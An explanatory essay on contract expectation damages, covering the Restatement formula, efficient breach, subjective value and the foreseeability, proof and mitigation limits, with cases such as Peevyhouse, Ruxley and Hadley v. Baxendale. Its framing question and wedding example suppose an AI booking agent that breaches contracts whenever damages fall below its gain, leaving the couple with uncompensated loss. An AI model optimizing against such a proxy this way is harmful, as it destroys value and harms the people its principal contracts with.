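# Expectation damages and the real loss from breach: whether an AI agent could exploit the difference

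## What are expectation damages, and why are they called the price of breach?

Expectation damages are the money that courts in common-law countries ordinarily award when someone breaks a contract. Courts intend the award to leave the other party as well off as if the contract had been performed.

A contract is an exchange of promises, or of a promise for something done at once, that a court will enforce. *Contract Remedies* (Mahoney, 1997) explains that people make contracts because each side values what it gets above what it gives up. But at least part of the performance lies in the future, and circumstances may change. If a supplier's costs double or a better customer appears, a promise that looked profitable in January may be a burden by April. A party who fails to do what the contract requires, without a legal excuse, commits a breach. The party who owes the performance is the promisor,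 and the party owed it is the promisee.

After a breach, a court could order the promisor to perform, a remedy called specific performance. Anglo-American courts usually award money instead, and order performance only in special cases.

### The formula

American courts draw heavily on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a treatise by the judges, academics and practitioners of the American Law Institute. Restatements are not binding, but courts often cite them as if they were law, as Open Casebook's *Remedies* notes. Section 344 distinguishes three interests a remedy may protect. The expectation interest is the promisee's interest in ending up where performance would have put him. The reliance interest is his interest in returning to where he was before the contract, and the restitution interest covers only the benefit he has conferred on the other side.

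The expectation, reliance and restitution interests can differ widely in amount. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000 that will cost him $90,000. The owner repudiates the contract after the builder has spent $60,000. The builder has been paid nothing and can salvage nothing. His expectation interest is $70,000, the price less the $30,000 he no longer has to spend. His reliance interest is the $60,000 he has spent. If the unfinished building is worth $40,000 to the owner, the builder's restitution interest is $40,000. Courts ordinarily protect the expectation interest.

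Section 347 turns that interest into a sum. With its last item split in two, the formula is:

damages = loss in value + other loss − cost avoided − loss avoided

Loss in value is what the missing or defective performance would have been worth to the promisee. Barnes, in *The Meaning of Value in Contract Damages and Contract Theory* (1996), cautions that "value" means the whole benefit before subtracting the promisee's costs, not her profit. A landlord, for example, receives the whole rent, and his profit is what remains after upkeep. Other loss is harm that the breach itself causes, such as the expense of finding a replacement or the profits a factory misses while it lacks a machine (a consequential loss). Cost avoided is what the promisee saves by not performing her own side, often the unpaid price. Loss avoided is what she salvages by other means, such as using a substitute.

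In everyday cases, expectation damages can be calculated with one subtraction. The Massachusetts jury instruction *Damages* (2024) gives the example of a builder who abandons a $400,000 house after the owner has paid him $300,000. Another builder finishes it for $120,000. The owner has spent $420,000 in total, so he recovers $20,000, plus any loss from the delay. Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints a similar rule from the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state. A buyer who makes a reasonable substitute purchase recovers the difference if it cost more than the contract price, adjusted for other losses and savings.

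Expectation damages are meant to reflect what performance was worth to the particular promisee, whatever her tastes. But according to the Restatement's own comments, courts often use market price instead and leave out losses that the promisor could not foresee or the promisee cannot prove.

### Perform or pay

A promisee regards damages as compensation, but for a promisor deciding whether to perform, they are the price of not performing. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, built an account of legal duty from the promisor's point of view. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he advised anyone who wants to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. Such a man doesn't care about right and wrong, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he tries to predict what the courts will do. On this view, the duty to keep a contract is only "a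 prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it".

Holmes wanted to stop lawyers from confusing the legal and moral senses of the same word; he did not mean to be cynical. *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law* reports that he doubted as early as 1872 that there is, strictly speaking, a duty to perform. He admitted an exception for the relatively few cases in which a court orders performance and will imprison a defendant who disobeys, but he thought they were a poor basis for a general theory.

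According to *Holmes's Path*, the bad man sees a contract as an option to perform or pay damages. Some economists have since taken "option" in its financial sense, as the right to buy something at a stated price, the strike price, until a stated date. Mahoney describes a line of research that treats a seller who has promised to deliver as holding an option to buy back the buyer's right to delivery. The option expires on the day performance is due, and its strike price is the damage award.

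In this sense damages are a price, though an odd one, because the promisee has no say in it. Under the ordinary rule, the promisor can breach without her consent, and a court sets the sum afterwards. *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (Markovits and Schwartz, 2011) contrasts this with a rule under which he would need her consent and would have to buy his release for whatever she was willing to accept.

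Three quantities are enough to describe his choice:

- g, the gain from breach, is what the promisor gains by not performing, before he pays anything for the breach.
- D, the price of breach, is everything he expects to pay because of the breach, his own legal costs included.
- L, the real loss, is everything the breach costs the promisee by her own valuation, before any payment and before legal costs.

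### The argument for efficient breach

Holmes had only described the choice between performing and paying, but in the 1970s scholars began to recommend it. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, traces this theory to a 1970 article by Robert Birmingham and its influence to Richard Posner's 1972 textbook, *Economic Analysis of Law*. The theory answered Lon Fuller and William Perdue's 1936 question of why the law should give a disappointed promisee gains she never had, when it could simply reimburse what she had spent.

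Klass gives a numerical example. A seller has agreed to supply 100 units at $10 each, which cost him $8 each to make, so he earns $2 per unit. The buyer spends another $6 per unit to make a product that sells for $18, and also earns $2. Then a third party with a cheaper production method offers the seller $13 per unit. The seller cannot make more than 100 units and the buyer cannot find replacements, so only one of them can have the goods. Selling to the third party would raise the seller's margin from $2 to $5, so his gain from breach, g, is $3 per unit, and the buyer's loss, L, is $2. The seller breaches, pays the buyer $2 per unit and is still $1 ahead, and the goods go to the firm that can create more value with them. If the offer were $11, g would be only $1, less than the $2 he would owe in damages, so he would perform.

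The same reasoning applies when the seller's costs rise. If a fire raises them to $11 a unit, he loses $1 by performing and $2 by paying damages, so he performs. That is the right result, since the two firms together spend $17 on something that sells for $18. If his costs rise to $13, he would lose $3 by performing, so he breaches, and the firms avoid spending $19 on something that sells for $18.

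The general argument takes two lines:

the promisor breaches if g > D

the breach is efficient if g > L

A promisor who considers only his own balance applies the top line, but anyone who cares about the parties' combined wealth wants him to apply the bottom one. If D equals L, the two conditions are the same. He then breaches exactly when his gain exceeds the promisee's loss, even if he doesn't care about her, because he has to pay for that loss in damages.

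All of this therefore depends on damages equalling the real loss. In an example of Mahoney's where they don't, a buyer orders a machine for $250 and spends $50 adapting his plant, after which the machine will be worth $375 to him. If it never arrives, he is $125 worse off than he would have been with it. The seller then finds that the machine will cost $350 to build, so he would lose $100 by performing. Since g is $100 and L is $125, the seller ought to build it, and he will if he would otherwise owe $125 in damages. But if a court would award only the $50 that the buyer spent on his plant, the seller will breach and come out $50 better off, while the two of them together end up $25 worse off. Mahoney uses these figures against reliance damages, but the arithmetic is the same for an expectation award that is too low. Whenever g lies between D and L, the promisor gains by breaching but the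 promisee loses more than the promisor gains, which makes it a value-destroying breach. Damages above L cause the opposite mistake, making promisors perform when performance costs more than it is worth.

Many theorists reject the argument even where damages match the loss perfectly. They hold that a profitable breach is still a broken promise, and that the law should not encourage it. *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (Brooks, 2006) lists Daniel Friedmann and Peter Linzer among the critics. These critics dispute whether efficiency is the right test, but damages that fall below the loss are a problem even for people who accept that test.

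According to Klass, few economists still defend the simple theory either. Markovits and Schwartz call it vacuous, because parties who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome under any remedy. If breach would destroy value, the promisee can pay the promisor to perform. This objection is strong when bargaining is easy and there is time for it, but when bargaining is difficult, or the promisor has already sold to someone else, the outcome depends on the size of D. Klass also quotes a more practical doubt from the Restatement's drafters, that the economic analysis assumes courts can measure value with a certainty they often lack.

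### A wedding date

Suppose a photographer lets a software agent manage his bookings. The agent has sold a Saturday in June to a couple for $3,000, which they have not yet paid. If the photographer drops out, the couple can hire a substitute for $3,500, but they chose him for his style and value the substitute's work $1,500 less than his. They would lose $500 in money and $1,500 in the value of the pictures to them, so their loss L is $2,000.

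Another client now offers $4,200 for the same day. The date is worth exactly that much to this client, who would therefore gain nothing from the deal. The photographer's work is the same either way, so g is $1,200.

A court would award the couple the $500 difference in price so, leaving legal costs aside, D is $500, well below g. The agent breaches, pays the $500 and keeps $700 for the photographer. The couple are left with $1,500 of uncompensated loss, which is the shortfall, u. Without legal costs, u is L minus D. Any legal costs of the promisee's own add to it.

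| | Before damages | After damages of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | +$1,200 | +$700 |
| Couple | −$2,000 | −$1,500 |
| Other client | $0 | $0 |
| Total | −$800 | −$800 |

The payment moves $500 from one party to the other and doesn't change the total. (The table omits the substitute on the assumption that he could have found other work that day at the same fee.) The breach destroyed $800 of value, and the agent profited from it.

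The Restatement's formula would have given the right figure if a court had used the couple's own valuations. Suppose the first photographer's work was worth $6,000 to them and the substitute's $4,500. The loss in value is $6,000, and the other loss is the substitute's fee of $3,500. Subtracting the cost avoided, which is the unpaid $3,000, and the loss avoided, which is the $4,500 that the substitute's pictures are worth, leaves $2,000. The court arrives at $500 because it treats competent photographers as equally good and so puts the loss avoided at $6,000.

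If D were $2,000, the agent would turn down any offer below $5,000. Because D is $500, it accepts any offer above $3,500, so every offer between $3,500 and $5,000 leads to a breach that destroys value.

### The question

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that takes many steps toward a goal with little or no human approval in between. It may read messages, compare offers, and accept or cancel bookings. A human manager could do the same sums in the wedding example. But an agent instructed to maximize the photographer's income, net of any damages, could compare g with D for every booking every day, and its calculation would not include L.

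Damages are a proxy for loss, and the economic case for letting promisors choose between performing and paying relies on that proxy being accurate. Economists have long known that it may not be. Wickelgren, in *Cost of Completion versus Diminution of Value Damages for Deliberate Breach*, treats it as well known that when a buyer is likely to place a large personal value on performance, the more generous measure of damages is needed to prevent inefficient breach. It is less clear what would happen if an agent optimized against the proxy. The agent might do little harm if shortfalls are small or hard to spot in advance. Or it might select the contracts where damages are the least accurate measure of the loss. That would be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

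The question here is about promisors who can pay. A promisor without money faces a low price of breach even if damages exactly match the loss, because a court cannot collect from him. The photographer can pay the $500, and he could have paid the $2,000.

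## Why do courts not pay for what performance was worth to the promisee personally?

The couple in the wedding example lose $1,500 because a court treats one competent photographer as equal to another. In principle, expectation damages should reflect the couple's own tastes. They should therefore cover subjective value, meaning what performance is worth to this promisee above its market price, but courts leave most of it out when they calculate damages.

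### What a substitute replaces

The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg called the aim of contract remedies the indifference principle. Friedmann's *Economic Aspects of Damages and Specific Performance Compared* quotes him as saying that remedies should "make promisees indifferent between performance and legal relief". The promisee should be as content with the remedy as with the thing promised.

Damages based on market price can achieve this if the market offers a perfect substitute. In Friedmann's example, a buyer agrees to pay $10,000 for a new car that is worth $12,000 to him. The seller refuses to deliver, and the same car now costs $10,500 elsewhere. The buyer expected to gain $2,000, but $500 in damages is enough because he can still get the car by paying another $500.

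Now suppose the only car on sale at $10,500 is a model he likes less, worth $11,000 to him. If he buys it, he comes out $500 ahead instead of $2,000, so he has lost $1,500. A court that regards the two cars as equivalent still awards $500.

The same reasoning works for any contract. Let V be what the promised performance is worth to the promisee and P the contract price. Let S be what the substitute is worth to her and M what it costs. Performance would have left her better off by V − P, and the substitute leaves her better off by S − M. Her real loss is the difference:

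L = (V − P) − (S − M) = (M − P) + (V − S)

A market-price award covers M − P, the extra money she spends. If she has no legal costs, the shortfall is what remains:

u = V − S

For the couple, this is $6,000 − $4,500, or $1,500. The shortfall depends on how much worse the promisee considers the substitute, not on how badly she wants the performance. A couple who would pay $20,000 to avoid having no pictures, but who think all photographers are alike, lose only the $500. If the photographer drops out on the morning of the wedding and nobody can replace him, they lose all of V − P.

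Shortfalls of this kind should therefore be small for coal or wheat and larger for homes, ceremonies and anything made to the buyer's taste. (Even a buyer of coal, Friedmann points out, would rather have the coal than a lawsuit over the price difference, since suing takes money and effort.)

### Cost of completion or fall in market value

Damages for defective building work are harder to measure because an owner cannot easily exchange a defective house for a sound one. Courts choose between the cost of completion, which is what another contractor would charge to finish or correct the work, and the diminution in value, which is how much the defect lowers the property's market price.

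Under section 348 of the Restatement, owners who cannot prove their own loss in value with enough certainty may recover either the fall in market price or the reasonable cost of completing or correcting the work. They can recover the second amount only if it is not clearly disproportionate to the probable loss in value to them, which may differ from the loss in market price. In an illustration that Open Casebook reprints, a contractor agrees to build a monument in a customer's yard for $10,000 and abandons it after laying the foundation. Another contractor would finish it for $6,000. The monument is so ugly that it would lower the price of the house, but the customer still recovers the $6,000 because he wanted it.

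Neither measure is designed to equal the real loss. Leaving delay aside, an owner who has the money to finish the job loses at most the cost of completion, because she can pay for the work if it is worth more to her than that, and otherwise loses only what it was worth to her. The fall in market price is usually closer to the minimum she loses, since it leaves out whatever she personally hoped to enjoy.

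The gap between them was enormous in *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal and Mining Co* (1962), a decision of the Supreme Court of Oklahoma. Willie and Lucille Peevyhouse leased their farm to a coal company for five years of strip mining (digging coal from open pits). The company promised to restore the land afterwards by filling pits along the property line so that fences could cross them, smoothing the heaps of waste and clearing the creek crossing. It took the coal and admitted that it had not done the restoration work.

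Expert witnesses estimated the cost of the work at about $29,000, and the owners sued for $25,000. The jury awarded $5,000, which was more than the whole farm would have been worth after restoration. The court voted five to four to cut the award to $300, the largest loss in the land's market value that the evidence supported.

The majority doubted that an ordinary owner would pay $29,000 for improvements that added $300 to the value of his property. It held that the restoration clauses were incidental to the lease's main purpose, which was to mine coal at a profit, and that their economic benefit was grossly disproportionate to their cost. It also relied on an Oklahoma statute that bars a plaintiff from recovering more than he would have gained from performance. The majority indicated that an owner could still recover the cost of work that lowers the value of his land if that work is a main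 purpose of the contract.

But the company had admitted at trial that the Peevyhouses would not have signed without the restoration clauses. Justice Irwin stressed this in his dissent. According to a set of teaching notes on the Supreme Court of Oklahoma opinion, the owners would presumably have refused another $300 in place of the promise, so restoration was worth more than $300 to them.

Nobody established how much more than $300 the restoration was worth to the family. The company saved roughly $29,000 by leaving the land as it was. If restoration was worth $10,000 to them, the breach was efficient, although it left them $9,700 short even before legal costs. The breach destroyed value only if the work was worth more than $29,000 to them and they could not pay for it themselves. *Peevyhouse* is therefore better evidence that damages can fall far below the real loss than that the breach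 was wasteful. But because the company owed only $300 in damages, it had no financial reason to care whether it was.

The Oklahoma court drew on *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, a 1921 New York decision that Whitney's *Case brief* quotes at length. A builder put up a country house for more than $77,000 and sued for the unpaid $3,483.46. The contract called for wrought-iron pipe made in Reading. Some of the pipe came from other factories because of a subcontractor's oversight, and most of the plumbing was inside the walls by the time the owner found out. The builder offered evidence that the other brands were the same in quality, appearance and price.

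In *Jacob and Youngs Inc v Kent*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the owner could deduct only the difference in value, which would be "either nominal or nothing", and the builder won. Cardozo regarded the cost of replacement as the usual measure and departed from it only where that cost was grossly out of proportion to the good it would do. He also limited this exception to trivial and innocent defaults, writing that a "willful transgressor must accept the penalty of his transgression".

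That reservation could be expensive for a promisor who breaches after comparing the figures, but it didn't help the Peevyhouses. The dissent called the coal company's breach wilful, and the majority still applied the lower measure.

### An award in between

In *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, approved an award between the fall in a swimming pool's value and the cost of rebuilding it. Mr Forsyth had ordered the pool and a building to enclose it for £70,178.74. The contract specified a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches, but the finished pool was 6 feet 9 inches at its deepest and 6 feet in the diving area. The trial judge found that the pool was safe for diving and saw no evidence that its value had fallen. The only practical way to get the right depth was to demolish the pool and build another for £21,560.

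The trial judge gave Forsyth £2,500 for loss of amenity, meaning the pleasure or convenience he missed. The Court of Appeal raised this to the full £21,560, and the House of Lords restored the £2,500.

Lord Mustill explained why a householder should receive something even if his property has lost no value. People order such work to make their homes more comfortable and more to their taste, usually without planning to sell. If a builder could avoid paying damages by showing that the average buyer wouldn't mind the defect, part of his promise would be illusory. Mustill used the term "consumer surplus" for the amount by which a promise is worth more to the promisee than its financial benefit, and said that the law should compensate its loss. The builders had not challenged the £2,500, so the court did not strictly have to decide whether it was right, but Lord Bridge endorsed Mustill's reasoning.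 He observed that the rules on damages had developed almost entirely in commercial disputes, where judges could assume that each side cared only about money.

Friedmann objects that nobody in the case tried to find out what the missing depth was worth to Forsyth. Someone in Forsyth's position might have valued the shallow pool at little more than half its price, or might not have wanted it even for free. At best, he says, courts award a "reasonable value", which may differ from what performance was worth to the claimant.

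Even so, a rough award somewhere between nothing and the full replacement cost may be enough to make a builder do the job properly. The judges in *Ruxley* compared the benefit of a deeper pool with the £21,560 cost of replacing a finished one. A builder who is still digging saves far less than £21,560 by stopping early. Suppose the extra depth would have cost him £1,000. He gains by skimping if he expects to owe nothing for a shallow pool, but expecting to owe £2,500 is enough to make him dig to the specified depth, so the threat of a £21,560 award isn't needed.

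### Distress and spoiled occasions

A broken promise can also cause anger, humiliation or disappointment, and courts usually award nothing for these. The American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Restatement Second Contracts* reports that the Court has called this rule "hornbook law", meaning law so settled that it appears in basic textbooks. Section 353 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reprinted by Open Casebook, allows recovery for emotional disturbance only if the breach also caused bodily harm, or if serious disturbance was "a particularly likely result" of that kind of contract or breach.

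The official comment lists as examples innkeepers and their guests, the handling of dead bodies and the delivery of messages about a death. It does not mention weddings, and Sheridan (2011), in *Broken Promises*, found American courts divided on them. An Oklahoma bride whose dress never arrived had to marry in her travelling suit, and the state's supreme court refused her damages for mental anguish because she had suffered no physical injury. A Florida court turned down the parents of a bride after a video company filmed the wrong wedding at a nearby church. A court applying Pennsylvania law also turned down a couple who had ordered black-and-white wedding photographs and received ten colour ones.

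Louisiana courts have been more generous since at least 1903, when a bride received $575 because a shop failed to deliver four dresses for her trousseau. A later Louisiana court compensated a couple whose photographer took careless pictures, with exit signs and dirty dishes in the background, reasoning that people who hire a professional photographer are paying for enjoyment. In Ohio, a couple whose band did not appear recovered their deposit and further damages for distress, inconvenience and the reduced value of their reception. The court thought that returning the deposit alone would amount to no damages.

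English courts make a comparable exception for contracts meant to provide pleasure or peace of mind. Package holidays are the standard example. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours*, in the early 1970s, the Court of Appeal allowed a disappointed holidaymaker damages for his lost enjoyment. In *Farley v Skinner* (2001), the House of Lords extended the exception to a house buyer troubled by aircraft noise. It was enough that freedom from noise was a major or important part of his contract with the surveyor, even if it was not the sole purpose.

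In the wedding example, the $1,500 that damages leave out is the couple's lost enjoyment of the pictures, and it includes nothing for distress. Suppose the agent expects a court to add an amount x for the spoiled occasion. It would then expect to pay $500 + x for breach instead of $500. Since the photographer would gain $1,200 by taking the $4,200 booking, any x above $700 makes the breach unprofitable. If x is $1,500, damages equal the real loss and the agent rejects every offer below $5,000, as it should.

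Courts may also award more than the promisee lost. Sheridan describes a Connecticut case in which a bride received $4,500 from a photographer who had turned her away and denied knowing her. The award partly compensated her for the intentional infliction of distress, which is a tort (a civil wrong separate from breach of contract). If the agent expected to owe $4,500 in total, it would refuse any offer below $7,500. The gains from offers between $5,000 and $7,500 would then be lost, unless the couple's distress raised their loss to match the damages.

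### How good are the courts' reasons?

The most common defence of market-based measures is that courts cannot observe subjective value. Friedmann says that often the only way to appraise it is to take the plaintiff's word. Markovits and Schwartz, who defend money damages, also acknowledge that a court cannot protect a promisee's expectation without information about her gain.

The difficulty of measuring personal value does not justify treating it as zero. Lord Mustill pointed out that judges in several fields are used to putting figures on intangibles. If their estimates were too high about as often as they were too low, average damages would still be roughly right. When market-price awards are wrong, they are usually too low, because people tend to choose the supplier they like best.

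Personal value sometimes leaves evidence, such as the Peevyhouses' insistence on their clauses before any dispute arose. If the couple had paid $4,000 when equally competent photographers charged $3,000, the premium would suggest that the photographer's style was worth at least $1,000 to them. But the premium would not show how much more than that it was worth, and in the example there is no premium because the couple paid less than the substitute's price.

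Courts also worry that, after a breach, the promisee has reason to exaggerate how much she valued the performance. Whitney, an economics teacher, suggests that the owner in *Jacob & Youngs* might have inserted the pipe clause as a trap, expecting the builder to overlook it. This worry is strongest for awards of the full cost of completion, which can give the promisee a windfall for a trivial defect. With a smaller award for lost enjoyment, she has less reason to set a trap. And a demand she made during negotiations is more credible than one she makes in court, because it could have lost her the deal.

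Whitney goes further and treats concern about the brand of buried sewer pipe as a sign of "a malfunctioning mind". Lord Mustill rejected that approach. In his view, neither the contractor nor the court may replace the customer's own expectation with what ordinary people would think sensible.

A claimant awarded the cost of completion may also keep the money without having the work done. In *Ruxley*, Lord Jauncey gave the example of a house whose owner specified a course of blue bricks and got yellow ones. Replacing them would require extensive demolition, while the owner has lost only the pleasure of seeing blue bricks. An owner who received the full cost and didn't replace the bricks would enjoy what Lord Jauncey called a "gratuitous benefit". The trial judge was not satisfied that Forsyth intended to rebuild his pool. Forsyth was willing to promise to rebuild it if the damages were sufficient,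 but as Friedmann notes, that is different from being ready to rebuild regardless of the damages. Many people would accept a deeper pool at someone else's expense without thinking it worth £21,560.

If a promisee would rather keep the money than have the work done, the full cost is more than she lost. That is a reason to award less than the full cost, but not a reason to award only the loss in market price. Lord Jauncey himself accepted that courts are not normally concerned with how a plaintiff spends her damages once she has established her loss. Timothy Muris argued in a 1983 article that the choice between the two measures should take account of whether the promisee was likely to have valued the work personally. That would favour the Peevyhouses over a developer who intended to sell the land.

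### Measuring the lost surplus

Barnes proposes restating the damages rule in terms of the promisee's lost surplus, which is the total benefit she would have received from performance minus everything she would have given up to get it. A court would award this surplus plus the costs she had wasted and any new costs that the breach caused. A business's surplus is its profit, while a consumer's is the pleasure that remains after subtracting the money she spends and any other burdens. For a patient who pays a surgeon for a perfect nose, those burdens include pain.

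By their own valuations, the couple expected a surplus of $3,000 and get $1,000 with the substitute, so they have lost $2,000, the same as under the Restatement's formula. Barnes's main aim is to make the rule clearer, since "value" has several conflicting meanings in the existing rules. His version still limits recovery for losses that the promisee cannot prove or the promisor could not foresee. A court that treated the two photographers as equally good would still award only $500.

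Charles Goetz and Robert Scott discussed what they called idiosyncratic value in a 1977 article. A promisee who knows that ordinary damages will omit this value may want to pay the promisor extra, when they make the contract, to guarantee her a larger sum in case of breach. Exaggerating then costs her money, because the promisor will charge more for a larger guarantee. But courts have traditionally refused to enforce agreed sums that they regard as penalties, and a sum that reflects an unusual attachment can easily look like one. The couple would also have to realize, when they book, that a court may treat their photographer as interchangeable with any other.

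## Which real losses do the rules on foreseeability, proof and mitigation exclude?

Courts also exclude some financial losses, which are easier to express in dollars than the couple's attachment to their photographer. Under the Restatement, a promisee cannot recover expectation damages for loss that the promisor had no reason to foresee, loss that she cannot prove with reasonable certainty, or loss that she could have avoided.

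American courts developed these limits mainly in the nineteenth century. According to *The New Business Rule and the Denial of Lost Profits* (1987), judges wanted more control over juries and less risk for entrepreneurs. The article quotes the contracts scholar E. Allan Farnsworth, who wrote that the American law of damages "has shown a marked solicitude for men who do not keep their promises".

### Foreseeability

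The leading case is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, decided by the English Court of Exchequer in 1854. The crankshaft of a steam mill in Gloucester had broken, and the millers needed to send it to engineers in Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. They paid a firm of carriers £2 4s. to take it. The carriers' clerk said it would arrive the next day, but the firm's neglect delayed it, and the mill stood idle for several extra days. The millers sued for their lost profits and won before a jury.

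On appeal, Baron Alderson ordered a new trial and laid down a two-part rule. A promisee can recover loss that arises "according to the usual course of things" from a breach of that kind. She can also recover loss that both parties may reasonably be supposed to have contemplated, when they made the contract, as the probable result of a breach. She can therefore recover an unusual loss if she told the promisor about the special circumstances that would cause it.

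The millers failed on both limbs. Alderson thought most millers who sent off a broken shaft would lose no profits through a delay, since they might have a spare or their other machinery might also be out of order. He said these millers had told the carriers only that they were millers and that the article was a broken mill shaft.

Although the court in *Hadley v. Baxendale* said the carrier had not been told that the mill had stopped, the report of the case records that the millers' servant told the clerk so. *The Myth of "Expectation Interest"* (Gordley, 2020) recounts Victor Goldberg's evidence that the reporter did not make this up. The trial judge later recalled "a most distinct notification" to the carrier. On Goldberg's account, courts applying *Hadley* asked for almost a century whether the promisor had tacitly accepted the extra risk, and mere knowledge of it was not enough. That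 changed in 1949, when the English Court of Appeal held in *Victoria Laundry v. Newman* that knowledge was enough.

Section 351 of the Restatement takes the later view and excludes loss that, when the contract was made, the promisor "did not have reason to foresee as a probable result of the breach". He has reason to foresee loss that follows from the breach in the ordinary course of events, or from special circumstances that he had reason to know about. But a court may limit damages even for foreseeable loss if full damages would be disproportionate. In one illustration, a trucker is late returning a repaired machine, knowing that the customer's factory cannot reopen without it. A court may still refuse to award the lost profits because they far exceed his fee and the parties had no elaborate written contract.

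Eric Posner (1997) argues in *Contract Remedies: Foreseeability, Precaution, Causation and Mitigation* that "foreseeable" describes the test poorly. Any carrier can foresee that some customers will lose far more than others. He thinks that when courts call a loss unforeseeable, they mostly mean that it is much larger than the average loss from that kind of breach. If so, the gap between damages and real loss under *Hadley* is largest for the promisees with the most at stake.

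### Proof

Section 352 bars recovery beyond the amount that the evidence establishes "with reasonable certainty". The rule mostly affects lost profits, since nobody can observe what a business would have earned if the promisor had performed.

*The Missing Elements of Contract Damages* (Engler and Heyman, 2011) discusses a well-known example in which the boxer Jack Dempsey agreed to fight Harry Wills for the heavyweight championship. The Chicago Coliseum was promoting the match and was to take a percentage of the ticket revenue. Dempsey broke the contract and fought Gene Tunney instead. The court refused to award the Coliseum its lost profits because they were too speculative, since it could not estimate ticket sales for a match that never took place. The Coliseum recovered very little.

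New businesses have had the most trouble recovering lost profits. Under the new business rule, some states refused to award them any, reasoning that a firm with no past profits cannot show what its future profits would have been. Ohio still applied the rule strictly in 1987, but by then a growing majority of American courts let a new business try to prove its case. The State Bar of Michigan notes that Michigan had rejected the distinction between new and established businesses in 1976. New Jersey's supreme court joined the majority in *Larry Schwartz v. Nicholas Menas*, but told trial judges to examine such claims carefully because new businesses find it much harder to meet the standard.

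Courts require less proof of profits that would have come from the broken contract itself. The New York State Bar Association's *Limitations on the Recovery of Lost Profits* quotes a federal appeals court's distinction between these profits and consequential ones, which would have come from the promisee's other business dealings. In that case, *Tractebel*, a buyer repudiated a long-term contract for electricity. The trial judge refused damages because they depended on twenty years of future prices and costs. The appeals court reversed that decision because every long-term contract involves such unknowns. Gordley describes an Alaskan roofer who recovered lost profits on little more than his own testimony that he would have made between $15,000 and $18,000 on the job.

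The promisor causes some of the difficulty of proving loss, because his breach prevents the events that would have supplied the evidence. Many courts therefore resolve doubts about the amount against him once the promisee has shown that she lost something. Where they don't, the errors all favor the promisor. Suppose a new shop was equally likely to have earned $40,000 or nothing. Its expected loss is $20,000. A court that awarded $20,000 in every such case would be right on average, while one that insisted on certainty would award nothing in any of them. A promisor who can estimate the odds knows that the loss is real, even if the shop can't prove it.

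### Mitigation

Under Section 350, the promisee cannot recover any loss that she could have avoided after the breach "without undue risk, burden or humiliation", but she can still recover the loss if she made a reasonable effort to avoid it and failed.

In an example from Posner, a buyer will lose $100 if she does nothing after the seller's breach, but only $50 if she buys a substitute. If courts awarded her whatever she lost, she would be equally well off either way and would have no reason to buy the substitute. The mitigation rule fixes her damages at $50 whatever she does. She then buys the substitute to avoid losing the other $50, which reduces her and the seller's combined loss by $50.

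Unlike the rules on foreseeability and proof, the mitigation rule creates no shortfall for a promisee who mitigates properly, since her damages cover the smaller loss that remains and the cost of reducing it. A shortfall arises if she fails to act or if the court misjudges what was reasonable. Some courts, for example, have refused to compensate buyers for risky attempts to limit a loss when those attempts failed. Posner reports the criticism that a court should ask whether the attempt was worth making given the odds at the time.

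### A late gear

Suppose a baker orders a replacement gear for her dough mixer at a price of $400. The supplier knows that the mixer cannot run without it. The gear arrives ten working days late, and she loses money in several ways:

- Her ordinary bread earns $600 a day in profit, so ten idle days cost her $6,000. From the fourth day she could have hired a mixer for $200 a day, but she didn't. Three idle days and seven days' hire would have cost $3,200.
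- An airline cancels a catering order on the second day, and she loses $20,000 of profit. She never mentioned the order to the supplier.
- She misses a food fair on the third day, where she meant to launch a new line of pastries. The supplier knew about the fair. She reckons she lost $5,000, but she has no sales record to prove it.

| Loss | Amount | What the rules remove | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
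| Ordinary bread | $6,000 | $2,800 (mitigation) | $3,200 |
| Airline order | $20,000 | $20,000 (foreseeability) | $0 |
| New pastries | $5,000 | $5,000 (proof) | $0 |
| Total | $31,000 | $27,800 | $3,200 |

Suppose instead that the supplier delayed deliberately. He had one gear in stock, and another customer offered him $8,000 more for it, the full value to that customer of having it at once. Leaving legal costs aside, breach costs the supplier $3,200, so he accepts the offer and keeps $4,800. Even if the baker had hired the mixer, she would have lost $28,200. Subtracting the $8,000 gain from the other sale, the breach would have destroyed $20,200 of value.

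The waste comes from the $25,000 of loss that she could not have avoided and cannot recover, not from the mitigation rule. If the bread were her only concern, she could limit her loss to $3,200, and a rival offer of $4,000 would be worth accepting. Without that rule, the supplier would have to pay for all ten idle days and would refuse the offer.

### Why the law might leave a gap on purpose

Economists have defended *Hadley* as a way to make people reveal what they stand to lose. Posner traces the idea to work in the early 1970s, and Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner published an influential version in 1989. They argued that a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise, can be made deliberately unattractive to the better-informed party so that she reveals what she knows to escape it. They called this kind of rule a penalty default.

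Suppose half of a carrier's customers would each lose $1,000 from a late delivery and the other half would each lose $100, and the carrier cannot tell them apart. One delivery in ten is late, but the carrier can reduce that to one in fifty by spending $50 per delivery on extra care. For a customer who would lose $1,000, the extra care saves $80 on average, which is more than it costs. For a customer who would lose $100, it saves only $8.

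If the carrier is liable for every loss in full, it expects to pay $55 per delivery on average, and in a competitive market it adds $55 to everyone's price. It takes no extra care, because that would cost $50 per delivery and save only $44. A high-stakes customer doesn't reveal her stakes, because the carrier will compensate her anyway and, if it knew, would charge her $70 ($50 for care and $20 for the remaining risk). Low-stakes customers pay $55 for protection worth $10, and some stop using the service.

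Suppose instead that *Hadley* limits damages to $100 unless the customer has disclosed higher stakes. A high-stakes customer who says nothing pays an extra $10 and bears an average loss of $90 herself, for a total of $100. Disclosing her stakes costs her only $70, so she discloses them. The carrier then takes appropriate care with her delivery, and the low-stakes customers pay $10.

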